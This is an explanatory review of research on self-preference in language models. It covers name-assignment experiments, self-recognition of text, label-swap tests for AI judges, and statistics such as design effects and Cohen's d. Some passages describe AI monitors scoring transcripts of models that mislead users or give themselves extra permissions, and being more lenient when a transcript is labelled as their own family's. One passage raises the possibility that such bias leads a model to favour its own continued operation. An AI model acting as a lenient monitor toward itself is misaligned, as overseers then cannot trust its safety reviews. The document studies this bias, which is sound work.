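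These newer experiments varied the company under discussion but not the model's identity. Claude may favour Anthropic because it identifies with its maker, or because its training gave it a high opinion of the company. In its reasoning about the investment, Claude sometimes said it worked for Anthropic and had a conflict of interest, so it connected the company with itself. Asking the same questions with a prompt that calls the model ChatGPT would show whether that connection affects the answer.

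### Does mentioning a name have the same effect?

The line "You are ChatGPT" might prime the model, meaning that the mention of ChatGPT alone brings up positive associations with it. To test this, Lehr and colleagues wrote prompts that contained a name but denied that it was the model's. If priming explains the results, "You are not ChatGPT" should increase the preference for GPT almost as much as "You are ChatGPT" does.

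They tried three wordings. The percentages show how often each model favoured its real name over the other.

| Prompt denies a name and adds | GPT-4o: not ChatGPT | GPT-4o: not Gemini | Gemini: not Gemini | Gemini: not ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| that it is a different prominent model | 42% | 77% | 81% | 85% |
| only that it is not any other model from that company | 50% | 38% | 87% | 71% |
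| that it is a major model from a different family | 44% | 82% | 77% | 87% |

No denial had nearly as large an effect as "You are ChatGPT", which produced 94 percent in GPT-4o. Mentioning the name alone therefore can't account for the main result. Lehr and colleagues go further, saying the experiments decisively support their explanation that the preference depends on the model identifying with a name.

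The middle row fits that explanation badly. GPT-4o supported Gemini more after reading that it was not Gemini than after reading that it was not ChatGPT, and Gemini 2.0 Flash likewise supported a name more after reading that it was not that model. Priming predicts both results. The other two wordings add that the model is a different well-known model. Because the task then offers only two names, a model told that it is not Gemini might infer that it is GPT. Identity seems to outweigh priming when the prompt gives the model enough information to infer which model it is, and priming seems to have a visible effect otherwise. Lehr and colleagues accept that both may play a part.

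The table also shows that Gemini 2.0 Flash favoured its real name in at least 71 percent of pairings, regardless of what the prompt denied. The researchers ran the names task with no system prompt on GPT-4o but not on Gemini, so there is no proper baseline for Gemini. It may have favoured "Gemini" over "GPT" before any prompt told it who it was, perhaps because of Google's training.

### What the invented model rules out

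A model told that it is Claude may favour Claude because it already had a good opinion of Claude. Using an invented model, Kingo, rules this out. When told in the prompt that it was Kingo, trained by an equally fictitious company called Ramp AI, GPT-4o favoured Kingo over GPT in 99.9 percent of pairings. Gemini 2.0 Flash did the same in 94.5 percent. Both also favoured Ramp AI over their real makers, GPT-4o in every pairing and Gemini in 80 percent.

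This is the strongest of the controls, but it does not rule out priming. A prompt that names the model Kingo also mentions Kingo and leaves out GPT, and the researchers tested denials only with real names. A prompt saying that Kingo is a language model trained by Ramp AI, without saying that Kingo is the model answering, would isolate the effect of mentioning the name.

### Can a neutral model still be playing a part?

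The preference mostly persisted when the models were told to be neutral, so Lehr and colleagues conclude that the models were not just playing the role the prompt gave them. With the milder instruction to "be neutral", GPT-4o still favoured itself in 86 percent of pairings, although it refused to answer 91 of 480 queries. Gemini stayed at 98 percent and never refused.

These results show that a simple instruction to be neutral is a poor remedy for the bias. They are weaker evidence about role-play, because the prompt still tells the model that it is ChatGPT and only changes the role to a neutral ChatGPT. The model may also play that neutral role badly, so bias that remains after the instruction doesn't rule out role-play.

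*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (2023) argues that a chat model's use of "I" is best understood as role-play. A model trained on human writing can play a human-like character, and that character may well show an instinct for survival. On this view, the model plays the assistant even when the prompt doesn't assign it a role, so removing the system prompt would not remove the role.

A sharper test would give the model an explicitly fictional part. The system prompt could say that the model is ChatGPT, and the user could ask it to fill in the list as Gemini would in a play. If the model gave Gemini the good words as consistently as when the system prompt said it was Gemini, acting would be enough to produce the result. If it kept giving them to GPT, that would suggest that an assigned identity has an effect that playing a part does not.

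### "Me" without a name

Lehr and colleagues also removed the names. The model had to pair each good or bad word with either a term for itself ("I", "me" or "myself") or a term for others ("they", "not me" or "other"). With no system prompt, GPT-4o gave the answer that favoured "me" in 99.9 percent of pairings, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did so in 78 percent. The researchers conclude that the models associate the self with good before they have a name, and that they weren't playing a role, because nobody had assigned them one.

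Models might pair "not me" with bad words simply because it contains a negation. A second version avoided this by comparing "us", "we" and "ourselves" with "them", "others" and "themselves". The results were still 98 percent for GPT-4o and 81 percent for Gemini, so the negation cannot explain the whole effect.

A larger problem is that people wrote most of the text the models learned from. If people tend to write more favourably about "us" than about "them", a model will learn to associate "us" with favourable words without applying either to itself. Lehr and colleagues suggest that the association may come from this early training. If so, the experiment may be measuring how people use English pronouns, much as the word-embedding research on names measured how people write.

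It is also unclear whom "me" refers to in this task. The words arrive in a message from the user, where "me" would normally mean the user, so a model might give "me" the good words out of politeness. Replacing "me" with "you" would help to separate these explanations. If the model favours itself, it should give the good words to "you", because the user would call it that. If it has merely learned that first-person words go with good ones, it should still prefer "me".

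### An association with the self, or with the name in the prompt

Lehr and colleagues propose that the models link "me" with good, and that when a prompt identifies a model by name, the name acquires the same link. This would explain why GPT-4o could favour Kingo at once, and why it favoured no one consistently when it had no name. The researchers also suggest that such a bias might make future models favour their own continued operation, though none of their experiments gave a model a choice about whether it kept operating.

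It was easier to convince GPT-4o and Gemini that they were Claude than that they were each other. Lehr and colleagues raise the possibility that this reflects self-love, since the models might conclude that they are Claude if they think both Claude and "me" are good. But if a model can show self-love by mistaking itself for a competitor, it becomes harder to say what would count as evidence against the self-love explanation.

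The opposing explanation is that the model favours whatever the prompt calls "you". Text written on behalf of a product usually praises it, and a model that has learned this pattern can continue it for any name, including Kingo, without any lasting association between itself and good. Both explanations predict that the preference will follow the assigned name, so the reversals in the main experiments do not help to choose between them.

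There appears to be no published reply to these experiments, but a dispute over earlier research raised the same issue. Lehr, Banaji and colleagues had reported that GPT-4o changed its attitude to Vladimir Putin after writing an essay for or against him, and changed it more when it had seemingly chosen which essay to write. They compared this to cognitive dissonance, the discomfort that leads people to align their attitudes with their actions. Cummins and colleagues objected in *Cognitive dissonance in large language models is neither cognitive nor dissonant* that an essay's content affected GPT-4o's evaluations regardless of who had written it, so the effect did not require anything like a sense of self. Lehr, Saichandran and colleagues (2025) answered in *Reply to Cummins et al* that they had claimed only that the model mimics the human pattern, and presented new data against the objection.

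The self-preference experiments need a similar comparison in which the model isn't judging itself. A prompt could introduce Maya, who works for the company that makes Kingo, and ask GPT-4o to complete the word list as Maya would. If GPT-4o gave Kingo the good words just as often as when it was told that it was Kingo, its knowledge of how people treat their own side would be enough to explain the result. If the preference were much weaker for Maya, something about being addressed as "you" would have to account for the difference.

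Whichever explanation is right, these data are mainly evidence about the ownership claim. The models never judged their own writing, so the experiments don't test whether a model scores its own output higher than other output, or higher than equally good output. They do show that telling a model who it is can change its answers. Because the experiments used random assignment, we can be confident that this effect is causal for the models tested.

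The claim about a stable self has much weaker support. The best evidence for it is that DeepSeek and Mistral each leaned towards their real names when both had the same assigned name. But GPT-4o readily switched names, and Gemini 2.0 Flash showed no overall preference for itself when it gave advice under its true name. A model might still have a stable association between "me" and good while the name attached to "me" keeps changing. But a model with only that association would favour whichever name it was last given, not itself as a particular system.

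## Separating who wrote it from who is said to have written it

Renaming a model in its prompt can change which name it favours. When a model judges two unsigned answers, it has to recognise its own text before it can favour that text for being its own. Researchers therefore need to know whether models can recognise their own writing, and whether they give higher scores to text they identify as their own.

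### Asking a model which text it wrote

Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024), in *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, tested whether models recognise their own news summaries and whether they prefer them. GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and a small Llama 2 model summarised 1,000 articles from XSum and 1,000 from CNN and the Daily Mail. Each model then saw an article with two summaries, its own and one by a person or another model. It was asked in one test which summary it had written, and in the other which it preferred. The researchers showed each pair in both orders and averaged the probability that the model gave to its own summary, so a score of 0.5 is chance.

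GPT-4 could recognise its own summaries to some extent, scoring 0.67 on XSum and 0.75 on the CNN articles. The other two models scored between 0.48 and 0.54. Three models are too few to show whether recognition and preference are related, so Panickssery and colleagues made more by fine-tuning (training a model further on a small set of examples). They trained some versions of GPT-3.5 to pick out their own summaries and others to do unrelated tasks with the same pairs. These are the results for versions trained and tested on the CNN articles.

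| What GPT-3.5 learned to choose | Recognition score | Preference score |
|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 0.48 | 0.43 |
| Its own summary (500 articles) | 0.96 | 0.97 |
| The more readable summary | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| The longer summary | 0.17 | 0.19 |
| The summary with more vowels | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Always the first summary | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The model's self-recognition and self-preference scores were almost perfectly correlated. Training on XSum also raised both scores on the CNN articles, so the model had not just memorised particular summaries. Panickssery and colleagues presented this as initial evidence that models prefer their own text because they recognise it, but said the correlation could not prove it.

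### Why the correlation does not settle the cause

Preference might come before recognition, since a model that can't tell who wrote a summary may answer the authorship question by picking the summary it likes better. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Davidson and colleagues in which models did this, choosing what seemed the best answer regardless of where it came from. The recognition score would then be a second measure of preference, so it would naturally agree with the first.

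Panickssery and colleagues tested for one kind of reversed causation. If fine-tuning had made a model's summaries better, the model might have recognised them by their quality. But judges slightly preferred the original models' summaries to those of the fine-tuned models, so better writing does not explain why the models became better at recognising their own summaries. The test does not settle whether a model answers the authorship question by choosing the summary it prefers.

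The unrelated tasks were meant to show that the relationship was not a side effect of fine-tuning, but they can easily be read as evidence that it was. All the questions have the same form, with an article, two summaries and an instruction to answer "1" or "2". A model that has learned to choose the longer summary may keep choosing it whatever the question. If GPT-3.5's own CNN summaries were usually the shorter ones, both scores would then fall to about 0.2, as they did. Similarly, a model trained to pick its own summary might keep picking it when asked which one it prefers. In that case, training would have changed both answers without recognition causing preference.

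Panickssery and colleagues point out that if a model recognises its own text by how wordy it is, training it to notice length also trains it to recognise itself. Adjusting for length would then remove part of the effect, as adjusting for familiarity can.

The original comparisons also didn't control for quality, and when Roytburg and colleagues retested the summaries with proxy answers, GPT-4's apparent favouritism disappeared.

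A better test would change whom a judge identifies as the author without training it to choose a summary. According to *From Implicit to Explicit* (2025), Ackerman and colleagues found a pattern of internal activity in a Llama 3 model that they could strengthen or weaken to make the model claim or deny that it had written a text. Researchers could alter this pattern while the model judges quality and see whether its verdict changes. They would also have to check that the alteration does not just make the model more agreeable in general.

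### Do newer models recognise their own writing?

In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) tested ten models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. Each model wrote 100 texts of about 100 words and 100 of about 500 words, ranging from stories to technical explanations. Each model then read all the texts, one at a time, and answered whether the text was its own. A model that always answered "no" would have been right 90 percent of the time. The models averaged 82 percent on the short texts and 72 percent on the long ones.

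When the models had to choose the author from a list of all ten, they were right 10 to 11 percent of the time, about what guessing would produce. But they attributed 94 percent of the short texts and 98 percent of the long ones to GPT or Claude models, which had written only 40 percent of them. In their reasoning, the models often associated these two families with high-quality text. A question about authorship can therefore measure how highly a model rates the text and well-known companies more than how well it recognises anyone's writing.

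These results conflict less with the 2024 ones than they first appear to. Panickssery and colleagues' main test used pairs in which one summary was always the model's own, and comparing two texts is easier than identifying one on its own. When shown a single summary, GPT-4 very rarely claimed authorship, even of summaries it had written. In one of Bai and colleagues' trials, GPT-5 reasoned that it should lean towards "no" because claiming authorship without certainty was a bad idea. In another, it ruled out GPT-5 as the author on the mistaken premise that GPT-5 had not been released. A model can therefore fail the test through caution or outdated knowledge, even if it detects something familiar in the text.

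One way around this is to examine the model's probabilities instead of asking it. In *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026), five models processed one another's responses to the same 20 prompts. Each model predicted the next token with lower entropy (less uncertainty) in its own responses than in any other model's. The difference was essentially absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and grew with size, reaching an average of 0.1 to 0.4 nats per token at about 70 billion.

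Larger models therefore respond differently to their own text, even though models do badly when asked to name its author. But the entropy result could reflect recognition of their own text or the preference for predictable text that Wataoka and colleagues proposed.

A model may have better evidence of whether it wrote a text if the text appeared earlier in the same conversation. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* reports that models can check their earlier internal activity to tell whether they intended to produce some text or someone else inserted it. A model acting as a judge usually sees its own answer in a new conversation, where that activity is no longer available.

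### Crossing the author with the label

Researchers can tell the judge who wrote a text instead of relying on it to recognise the author. If the labels are always true, researchers can't separate the effect of the label from that of the text, so they also need false labels. In a label swap, the judge sees the same text under different stated authors.

Panickssery and colleagues tried this by swapping the labels on their summaries. On XSum, GPT-4 gave its own summary an average probability of 0.73 when both labels were correct and 0.32 when they were swapped. The average of the two, 0.525, measures its preference for its own text with the labels balanced out, because each summary carries each label once. Half the difference, 0.205, is the effect of the labels. On the CNN articles, the probabilities were 0.94 and 0.89, so the average was 0.915 and the label effect was only 0.025.

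GPT-4 therefore mostly followed the labels on XSum and the text on the CNN articles. XSum summaries are single sentences, so they may have differed too little for the text to outweigh the labels. The Llama model ignored the labels in both collections.

On XSum, true labels barely changed GPT-4's preference for its own summaries, which was already 0.71 without labels, but false labels changed it a great deal. A small pilot, *An Idea on How LLMs Can Show Self-Serving Bias*, found something similar on 80 questions. Marking GPT-4's own answer "Your answer" moved a net 1 percent of its choices towards that answer, while marking a rival's answer the same way moved a net 15 percent towards the rival's. Self-recognition, which would make a true label redundant, is not a convincing explanation, because GPT-3.5 also reacted more to false labels on XSum even though it could barely recognise its own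 summaries.

### Judging choices instead of prose

In the story-ingredient experiment, *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues removed the models' own writing style. Each of the 200 ingredients is a prewritten sentence describing an event, a character, a setting or a style. The ten models, which included Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, only chose which 20 to use, so two models that chose the same ingredients would have produced identical text.

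Each model made 30 selections, for a total of 300. The selections still differed recognisably from model to model. A simple program that compared each selection with the others identified which model had made it 51 percent of the time, against 10 percent by chance. A judge had a harder task, because it saw one selection at a time, in shuffled order, with no labelled examples for comparison.

In the blind stage, every judge scored all 300 selections three times without knowing who had made them. The scores covered originality, coherence, how much the ingredients depended on one another, and whether the story was worth telling. Chae and colleagues then estimated the self effect with this model:

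score = baseline + self effect + judge + selector + selection

The judge term accounts for harsh and lenient judges. The selector term accounts for models whose selections score well with every judge, and the last term for selections that are unusually good or bad. The self effect applies only when the judge and the selector are the same model. If every judge, including Kimi, gives Kimi's selections an extra point, that point belongs to the selector term and Kimi's self effect is zero.

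This model produced the near-zero self effect of 0.003 points (95 percent interval −0.05 to 0.06). It leaves out two judges, Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3. For each quality, at least 81 percent of their scores were one of two neighbouring numbers.

The average self effect can be close to zero even when individual judges lean in opposite directions. When Chae and colleagues let the effect vary between all ten judges, its standard deviation was 0.41 points, so some judges may substantially favour or penalise their own selections.

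But the design excludes style, which is probably the best clue to authorship, so it can't tell us whether judges treat their own prose fairly. Chae and colleagues argue that the blind result also counts against familiarity as an explanation, since a judge's own selections should be the most familiar to it. That argument is weaker, because none of the judges wrote the sentences, and choosing a sentence does not necessarily make it more predictable to the judge.

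### The same selection under two labels

For the labelled stage, Chae and colleagues matched selections by quality, pairing one of a judge's own with another model's that the judge had scored within 0.25 points overall and 1 point on each of the four qualities. Each judge had 40 pairs and scored every selection separately, three times described as "your own selection" and three times as the work of "another language model". These are the average scores.

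| Who made the selection | "Your own selection" | "Another language model" | Effect of the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 | 0.42 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 | 0.43 |
| Effect of the true author | 0.01 | 0.02 | |

Cells in the same row differ only in the label, and cells in the same column differ only in the author. There is no sign that the judges detected the false labels. Like Nuttin's study of pairs of schoolgirls, the design compares how the same thing is judged as one's own and as someone else's.

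The bottom row is weaker evidence about unlabelled self-preference than it looks, because Chae and colleagues matched the selections on the judge's own blind scores. If a judge had favoured its own work in the blind stage, the matching would have hidden it. They treat the small author effect as a check that the matching worked. Evidence about unlabelled self-preference has to come from the blind stage.

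All ten judges gave higher scores to selections labelled as their own than to those labelled as another model's, but the gap arose in different ways. Compared with their blind scores, six judges raised their "own" selections and lowered the others. Claude Opus 4.7 raised its "own" by 0.28 points and left the others about the same, while GPT-5.5 lowered the others by 0.34 and did not raise its "own". Someone who saw only the gap between the labels might describe both models as self-favouring and miss this difference.

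This split depends on the blind scores being a fair baseline. In the sample prompts, only the labelled version says that the selector chose the ingredients as the most useful for writing a single story. That extra information might partly explain why Llama 4 Maverick gave lower scores under both labels than in the blind condition. A better baseline would include the same description without identifying the selector. The gap between the two labels is more reliable because it doesn't depend on the blind scores.

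### When the label is a famous name

Chae and colleagues used anonymous labels because real names have reputations. They describe an earlier experiment by Saraf and colleagues (2025), in which three commercial models scored blog posts with no label, a true label or a false one. The name Claude raised scores and the name Gemini lowered them. Claude therefore seemed to favour itself and Gemini seemed to dislike itself, but both might have held the same opinion of the two brands. This is plausible because models from many companies associated good writing with GPT and Claude when guessing in Bai and colleagues' experiment.

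Researchers who need to use real names can estimate the two effects by showing several judges the same labels. In this invented example, Claude and Gemini score the same posts out of 10.

| Judge | Labelled "Claude" | Labelled "Gemini" | Advantage of the Claude label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 8.0 | 7.4 | 0.6 |
| Gemini | 7.9 | 7.5 | 0.4 |

A test of Claude alone would show a bias of 0.6 points towards itself, and a test of Gemini alone would show a bias of 0.4 against itself. The two judges give the Claude label an average advantage of 0.5, which is the effect of its reputation. Claude gives it 0.1 more than that and Gemini 0.1 less, so after accounting for reputation, each judge favours its own name by 0.1 points. With only two judges, the 0.1 could also reflect some other difference between them, so a real study would need more judges.

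Anonymous labels avoid this calculation, because "your own selection" contains no brand and every judge reads the same words. But only one of the labels in the story experiment mentioned a language model. Marioriyad and colleagues (2025), cited by Chae and colleagues, found that judges favoured text attributed to an expert, then a human, then a language model, then an unknown source. Some of the 0.4-point gap could therefore be a penalty for the words "language model". Describing the selector as "a language model (you)" or "a language model (not you)" would remove this difference between the labels.

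### Label swaps by developers and others

AI companies have a practical reason to run these tests, since they use their models to review one another's behaviour. Anthropic described one such test in its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, which reports its tests of the new model. The judges read records of a model carrying out tasks and scored how safely it had behaved. In some records, the model did something unacceptable, such as misleading a user or giving itself more permissions. The prompt attributed each record either to Claude or to another company's leading model.

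A smaller model that was not one of the judges produced every record, so no judge could recognise its own work. The test therefore isolates the effect of the label. It matches the second row of the story experiment's table, in which another model is always the true author.

Claude Haiku 4.5 was measurably more lenient when the record was attributed to Claude, especially if the system prompt identified it as Claude. For Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, the difference was less than 0.2 points on a ten-point scale. For an early version of Mythos Preview, it was less than 0.1 points and not significantly different from zero. In September, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 reported that Mythos 5.1 was the first model since Opus 4.7 with a clear bias, though of only 0.1 points.

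Anthropic calls this "self-recognition bias", but the judge doesn't need to recognise anything, because the prompt tells it who the author is. The label also contains the name Claude, so reputation could contribute. Gemini might be just as lenient towards a record labelled "Claude", which could be checked by running the test on other companies' models. Haiku 4.5 showed stronger favouritism with the reminder than without it. The reminder shouldn't change Claude's reputation, so this result suggests that reputation isn't the whole explanation in that model.

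A judge may also treat the label as evidence about the author. If it has learned that Claude models usually behave safely, it might interpret an ambiguous action more charitably when the action is labelled as Claude's. That would not be self-favouritism, but the judge would still be a poor reviewer of the record, because a usually safe model can behave badly.

In *The Quiet Bundling*, two coding agents, Claude and OpenAI's Codex, graded 25 pieces of Python code randomly attributed to Claude, Codex, a human programmer or nobody. The paper found no meaningful evidence that either agent favoured its own company's label. Labels may matter less for code because a judge can check whether it works. The story scores fit this explanation only partly. The label changed the originality score by 0.53 points and the score for coherence, which is easier to check, by 0.29. But it changed the score for whether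 the story was worth telling by only 0.32, although that is as much a matter of taste as originality.

The way a prompt conveys authorship can also affect a model's verdict. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) found in *Self-Attribution Bias* that explicitly telling models they had produced something had little effect on their verdicts, but presenting it as their own earlier turn in the conversation had a larger one. A developer whose model reviews its work in the same conversation should therefore test that arrangement directly, even if swapping authorship labels has no effect.

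### What the words "your own" might do

The 0.4-point gap in the story experiment must come from the words in the prompt, but it is less clear how those words affected the judge.

The judge may have responded to the wording of the label without taking it to refer to itself. "Your own selection" suggests a more personal, considered choice than "another language model" does. If that difference is enough to change the score, the judge should give an equally high score to a choice described as someone else's "own selection".

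Courtesy may also raise the score. People tend to be kinder about work when its author is in the conversation, and "your" usually refers to the person who will hear the verdict. A model trained on such conversations may give a higher score after reading "your own", even though the author here is the judge itself. If so, it should also give higher scores to work described as the user's, whereas self-regard should raise the score only when the judge takes the work to be its own.

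Researchers could separate these explanations by adding labels that name the user or a third party. Each label should score higher than the neutral description "a selection" only in the cases shown in the table below.

| Label | Response to wording | Courtesy | Self-regard |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Your own selection" | Higher | Higher | Higher |
| "My own selection", written by the user | Higher | Higher | No change |
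| "Ravi's own selection", where Ravi is absent | Higher | No change | No change |

More than one explanation may be correct. Suppose the average score is 4.5 with the neutral description, 4.6 with Ravi's label, 4.8 with the user's label and 4.9 with the judge's own label. If the effects simply add up, wording accounts for 0.1 of the 0.4-point increase, courtesy for 0.2 and self-regard for 0.1.

Developers train models to be helpful to users, so a model may flatter the user more than anyone else. If so, using the user's label would make the calculation overestimate courtesy and underestimate self-regard. Researchers could add a version in which Ravi is also in the conversation and will read the scores. He would be owed the same courtesy as the user, but the model would have less reason to flatter him.

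In Chae and colleagues' follow-up with research proposals, the judges scored 90 proposals that another model had rewritten in a uniform style. The "own" label lowered the feasibility score but raised the scores for novelty and excitement by 0.2 points or slightly more. Neither courtesy nor self-regard obviously explains why a judge would call its own idea less practical. Perhaps the label made the judges see the proposals as more original, and they expected original ideas to be harder to carry out. Researchers who ask only for an overall score would miss these opposing effects.

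The label should also carry no information about quality. Testers could state in the prompt that independent reviewers had given the judge, the user and Ravi the same average score for past selections. If the judge still favoured "your own selection", that preference would be harder to explain as a reasonable guess based on the author's record.

Even then, the judge might be imitating how people usually score their own work. To check this, researchers could adapt the comparison with Maya by asking the judge how much higher Ravi would score his own selection than a stranger's, then comparing that gap with the gap in the judge's own scores.

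## Analysing the data without counting the same evidence many times

A model can give researchers thousands of answers in an afternoon. Suppose a researcher asks one model 1,000 times to compare its own story with a rival's, and the model picks its own 900 times. The researcher now knows precisely how this model responds to this pair of stories. But the experiment contains only one pair and one model. The model's story may simply have had the better ending, and another 1,000 runs would not show whether that explains the result.

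The unit of evidence is whatever researchers would need new examples of to test whether a result generalises. This is the story for a claim about how one model judges stories, and also the model if the claim is about language models in general. Lehr and colleagues ran 11,520 queries to test whether models give biased advice, but they used only two models and three scenarios. More queries on the same scenarios would not have revealed whether those scenarios were unusual.

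### Clustering and the design effect

Answers to the same prompt tend to resemble one another more than answers to different prompts do. This is called clustering. The intraclass correlation, ρ, measures it as the share of the variation in answers that comes from differences between prompts. It is 0 if answers to the same prompt are no more alike than any others, and 1 if a prompt gets the same answer every time. With m runs of each prompt, clustering multiplies the variance of the overall average by the design effect:

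design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Suppose a researcher runs 20 prompts 50 times each, and ρ is 0.5. The design effect is 1 + 49 × 0.5 = 25.5, so the 1,000 answers give about as much information as 1,000/25.5, or 39, independent ones. An analysis that ignores clustering would give an interval about five times too narrow. Running each prompt 500 times would raise the effective number only from 39 to 40. Running 200 prompts five times each would raise it to 333 with the same 1,000 answers.

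Showing every prompt under both labels lets researchers subtract one score from the other, which removes the effect of some prompts scoring high under either label. But the label may still affect some prompts more than others, so researchers should calculate ρ from the differences between the two scores.

### Counting players or turns at bat

The choice of unit of analysis decided an argument about whether baseball players with the initial K strike out more often. Nelson and Simmons had reported that these players struck out in 18.8 percent of their turns at bat, compared with 17.2 percent for other players (p = .002). McCullough and McWilliams (2010), in *Baseball players with the initial "K" do not strike out more often*, reanalysed the records of the same 6,397 players.

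The original analysis gave every player equal weight. For example, George Kell struck out 287 times in 7,323 turns at bat, or 3.9 percent, and Mike Kilkenny struck out 64 times in 116, or 55.2 percent. The average of their two rates is 29.5 percent, although together they struck out in 4.7 percent of their turns. When McCullough and McWilliams gave more weight to players with more turns and controlled for the years in which they played, the K difference fell from 1.3 percentage points (p = .012) to 0.5 (p = .083). Simonsohn concludes that players who bat less were driving the effect.

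Many of those players are pitchers, who bat rarely and badly. *Implicit Egotism on the Baseball Diamond* (Newman, Hernandez and colleagues, 2009) reports that pitchers struck out in 29 percent of their turns at bat and other players in 14 percent. Leaving out the pitchers reduced the K difference from 1.6 points to 1.0, which was still statistically significant, so pitchers explain only part of the difference.

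At the other extreme, McCullough and McWilliams also counted each of about 11 million turns at bat as a separate observation. The K difference was then 19.5 standard errors from zero, but 21 of the 26 letters had significant differences, even after a strict correction for the number of tests. They attribute this to the sample size, since almost any difference becomes significant in a large enough sample. Sample size is only part of the problem, because a large sample does not create differences where none exist.

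Turns at bat by the same player are not independent, and treating them as if they were can make chance differences look real. The K players averaged 1,745 turns each. If the correlation between turns by the same player (ρ) were only 0.02, the design effect would be 1 + 1,744 × 0.02 = 35.9. Dividing the test statistic of 19.5 by the square root of 35.9 gives 3.3, and the very unequal numbers of turns would reduce it further. The difference amounts to about four extra strikeouts in 500 turns at bat.

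### Prompts, word lists and models as samples

Psychologists have the same problem with the stories they show to participants. In *The Limits of Direct Replications and the Virtues of Stimulus Sampling*, Monin and Oppenheimer discuss their finding that people who imagine walking in on a man as he rolls three sixes think he has been rolling for longer than people who imagine him rolling two sixes and a three. A replication project repeated the experiment 36 times and found a significant effect in 30 of them. But Monin and Oppenheimer were more convinced by their own earlier study, which tested 16 different situations in one laboratory, because the replications had all used the same dice scenario.

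Word lists and prompts are also samples from a much larger set that researchers could have used. A mixed model takes this into account by estimating an average effect together with how much the effect varies between prompts and between models. In its simplest form,

y = β + u + v + e

Here y is one measured preference, in percentage points above an even split, and β is the average preference that researchers want to estimate. The term u is the amount by which a particular prompt raises or lowers the preference, v is the same for a particular model, and e is the variation between runs. If M models each answer P prompts R times, the uncertainty in β is

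standard error² = σᵤ²/P + σᵥ²/M + σₑ²/(P × M × R)

where each σ is the standard deviation of that term. Suppose the standard deviations are 10 points for prompts, 10 for models and 30 for runs, and five models answer 20 prompts 50 times each. The sum is 5 + 20 + 0.18, so the standard error is 5.0 points. Treating the 5,000 answers as independent would give about 0.5. Running everything ten times as often would change almost nothing, because R appears only in the last term, but using ten models would reduce the standard error to 3.9.

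A company that wants to know about one particular judge can leave out v, since it does not need to generalise to other models. For a claim about language models in general, even counting each model once can overstate the evidence. Six sizes of Qwen2.5 share a developer and much of their training, so they may provide little more evidence than one independent model.

The psychologist Daniel Lakens objected that psychologists aren't generalising from their stimuli at all, because they start with a theory and test its predictions. Yarkoni replies in *Induction is not optional (if you’re using inferential statistics)* that a successful prediction supports a theory only if the result would be unlikely without it, and an irrelevant difference between the stimuli could produce the same result. The same applies to a model that favours its own name when tested with a single word list, since something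 peculiar to that list could be responsible.

Monin and Oppenheimer consider four stories too few to treat as a random sample and give 30 as an example of a large set. They also point out that researchers have an incentive to use only one story, because those who use four may have to explain to reviewers why the effect was stronger in some than in others.

### What an effect size of −46.6 measures

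Lehr and colleagues told GPT-4o that it was Claude, then asked it to match the names GPT and Claude with "me" words and "not me" words. It matched GPT with "me" or Claude with "not me" in 0.1 percent of pairings. The researchers report this as a Cohen's d of −46.6, on a scale where a magnitude of 0.8 is conventionally considered large.

Cohen's d divides a difference by the standard deviation. Here the difference is between the average result, M, and an even split:

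d = (M − 0.5)/standard deviation of the answers

The published figures exactly match a pattern in which 236 of the 240 answers had every word on Claude's side and the other four each had one of their 12 words on GPT's side. This pattern gives d = −46.6. The next table shows how d changes with the number of answers that have one word on GPT's side.

| Answers with one slip, out of 240 | Pairings on GPT's side | Cohen's d |
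|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03% | −92.9 |
| 4 | 0.14% | −46.6 |
| 16 | 0.56% | −23.7 |

The result is practically the same in all three rows, but d varies fourfold. If there were no slips, the standard deviation would be zero and d would be infinite.

In a study of people, the standard deviation usually reflects how much people differ from one another. In this experiment it reflects how much one model's answers vary when it gets nearly the same request again. Researchers can reduce that variation just by lowering the sampling temperature. A huge d therefore means the model was extremely consistent. It isn't comparable to a d from a study of people, although Lehr and colleagues describe some of their effects as larger than those usually found in people.

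The raw difference is easier to interpret than d. GPT-4o matched GPT with "me" in 98.9 percent of pairings when the prompt gave its true name and 0.1 percent when the prompt called it Claude. That drop of almost 99 percentage points is clearly large, even without calculating d. In the advice experiments, d makes a small difference look large. GPT-4o's ratings of the two security products differed by only 0.12 on a seven-point scale, but d was 0.74. Lehr and colleagues report the averages beside d. Researchers should also report an interval for the raw difference, calculated from the variation between prompts or word lists as well as between runs.

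### When a few cases carry the result

A pooled result can depend on a handful of cases. Gallucci reanalysed the original name studies and found that most of the names did not support the hypothesis, while some showed the opposite effect. According to Simonsohn, Gallucci was concerned that a few names with large effects might be producing the pooled result. In one check, Gallucci swapped the names and places to see how often mismatched pairs would produce a false positive.

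However, testing names one at a time leaves less data for each test. McCullough and McWilliams demonstrated the problem by generating 10,000 random numbers with a true average of 3 and a standard deviation of 100. The whole set gave p = .026. When they split it into ten groups, only two had p below .05, and two had negative averages. We would therefore expect a small effect that is the same for every name to produce a mixture of weak and reversed results.

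It is more informative to check whether the results for different names vary by more than chance would produce, and to recalculate the total with each name left out in turn. In the study of cities named after saints, leaving out St. Louis turned a surplus of men into a shortfall.

In the blind scores from *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, the estimated self effect was 0.181 points with all ten judges. It fell to 0.003 without Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, which mostly gave each quality one of two neighbouring scores. Strangely, neither had scored its own sets much higher than the others. The difference was +0.04 for Llama and −0.08 for Mistral.

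They could still raise the estimate because the analysis compares each judge's scores with the other judges' scores. Suppose the others rate Llama's sets one point below average. A fair judge would do the same, but if Llama hardly varies its scores, it will not, and the analysis counts the difference as a self effect. If the overall estimate behaves roughly like a simple average, the two judges must have had self effects of about 0.9 points each.

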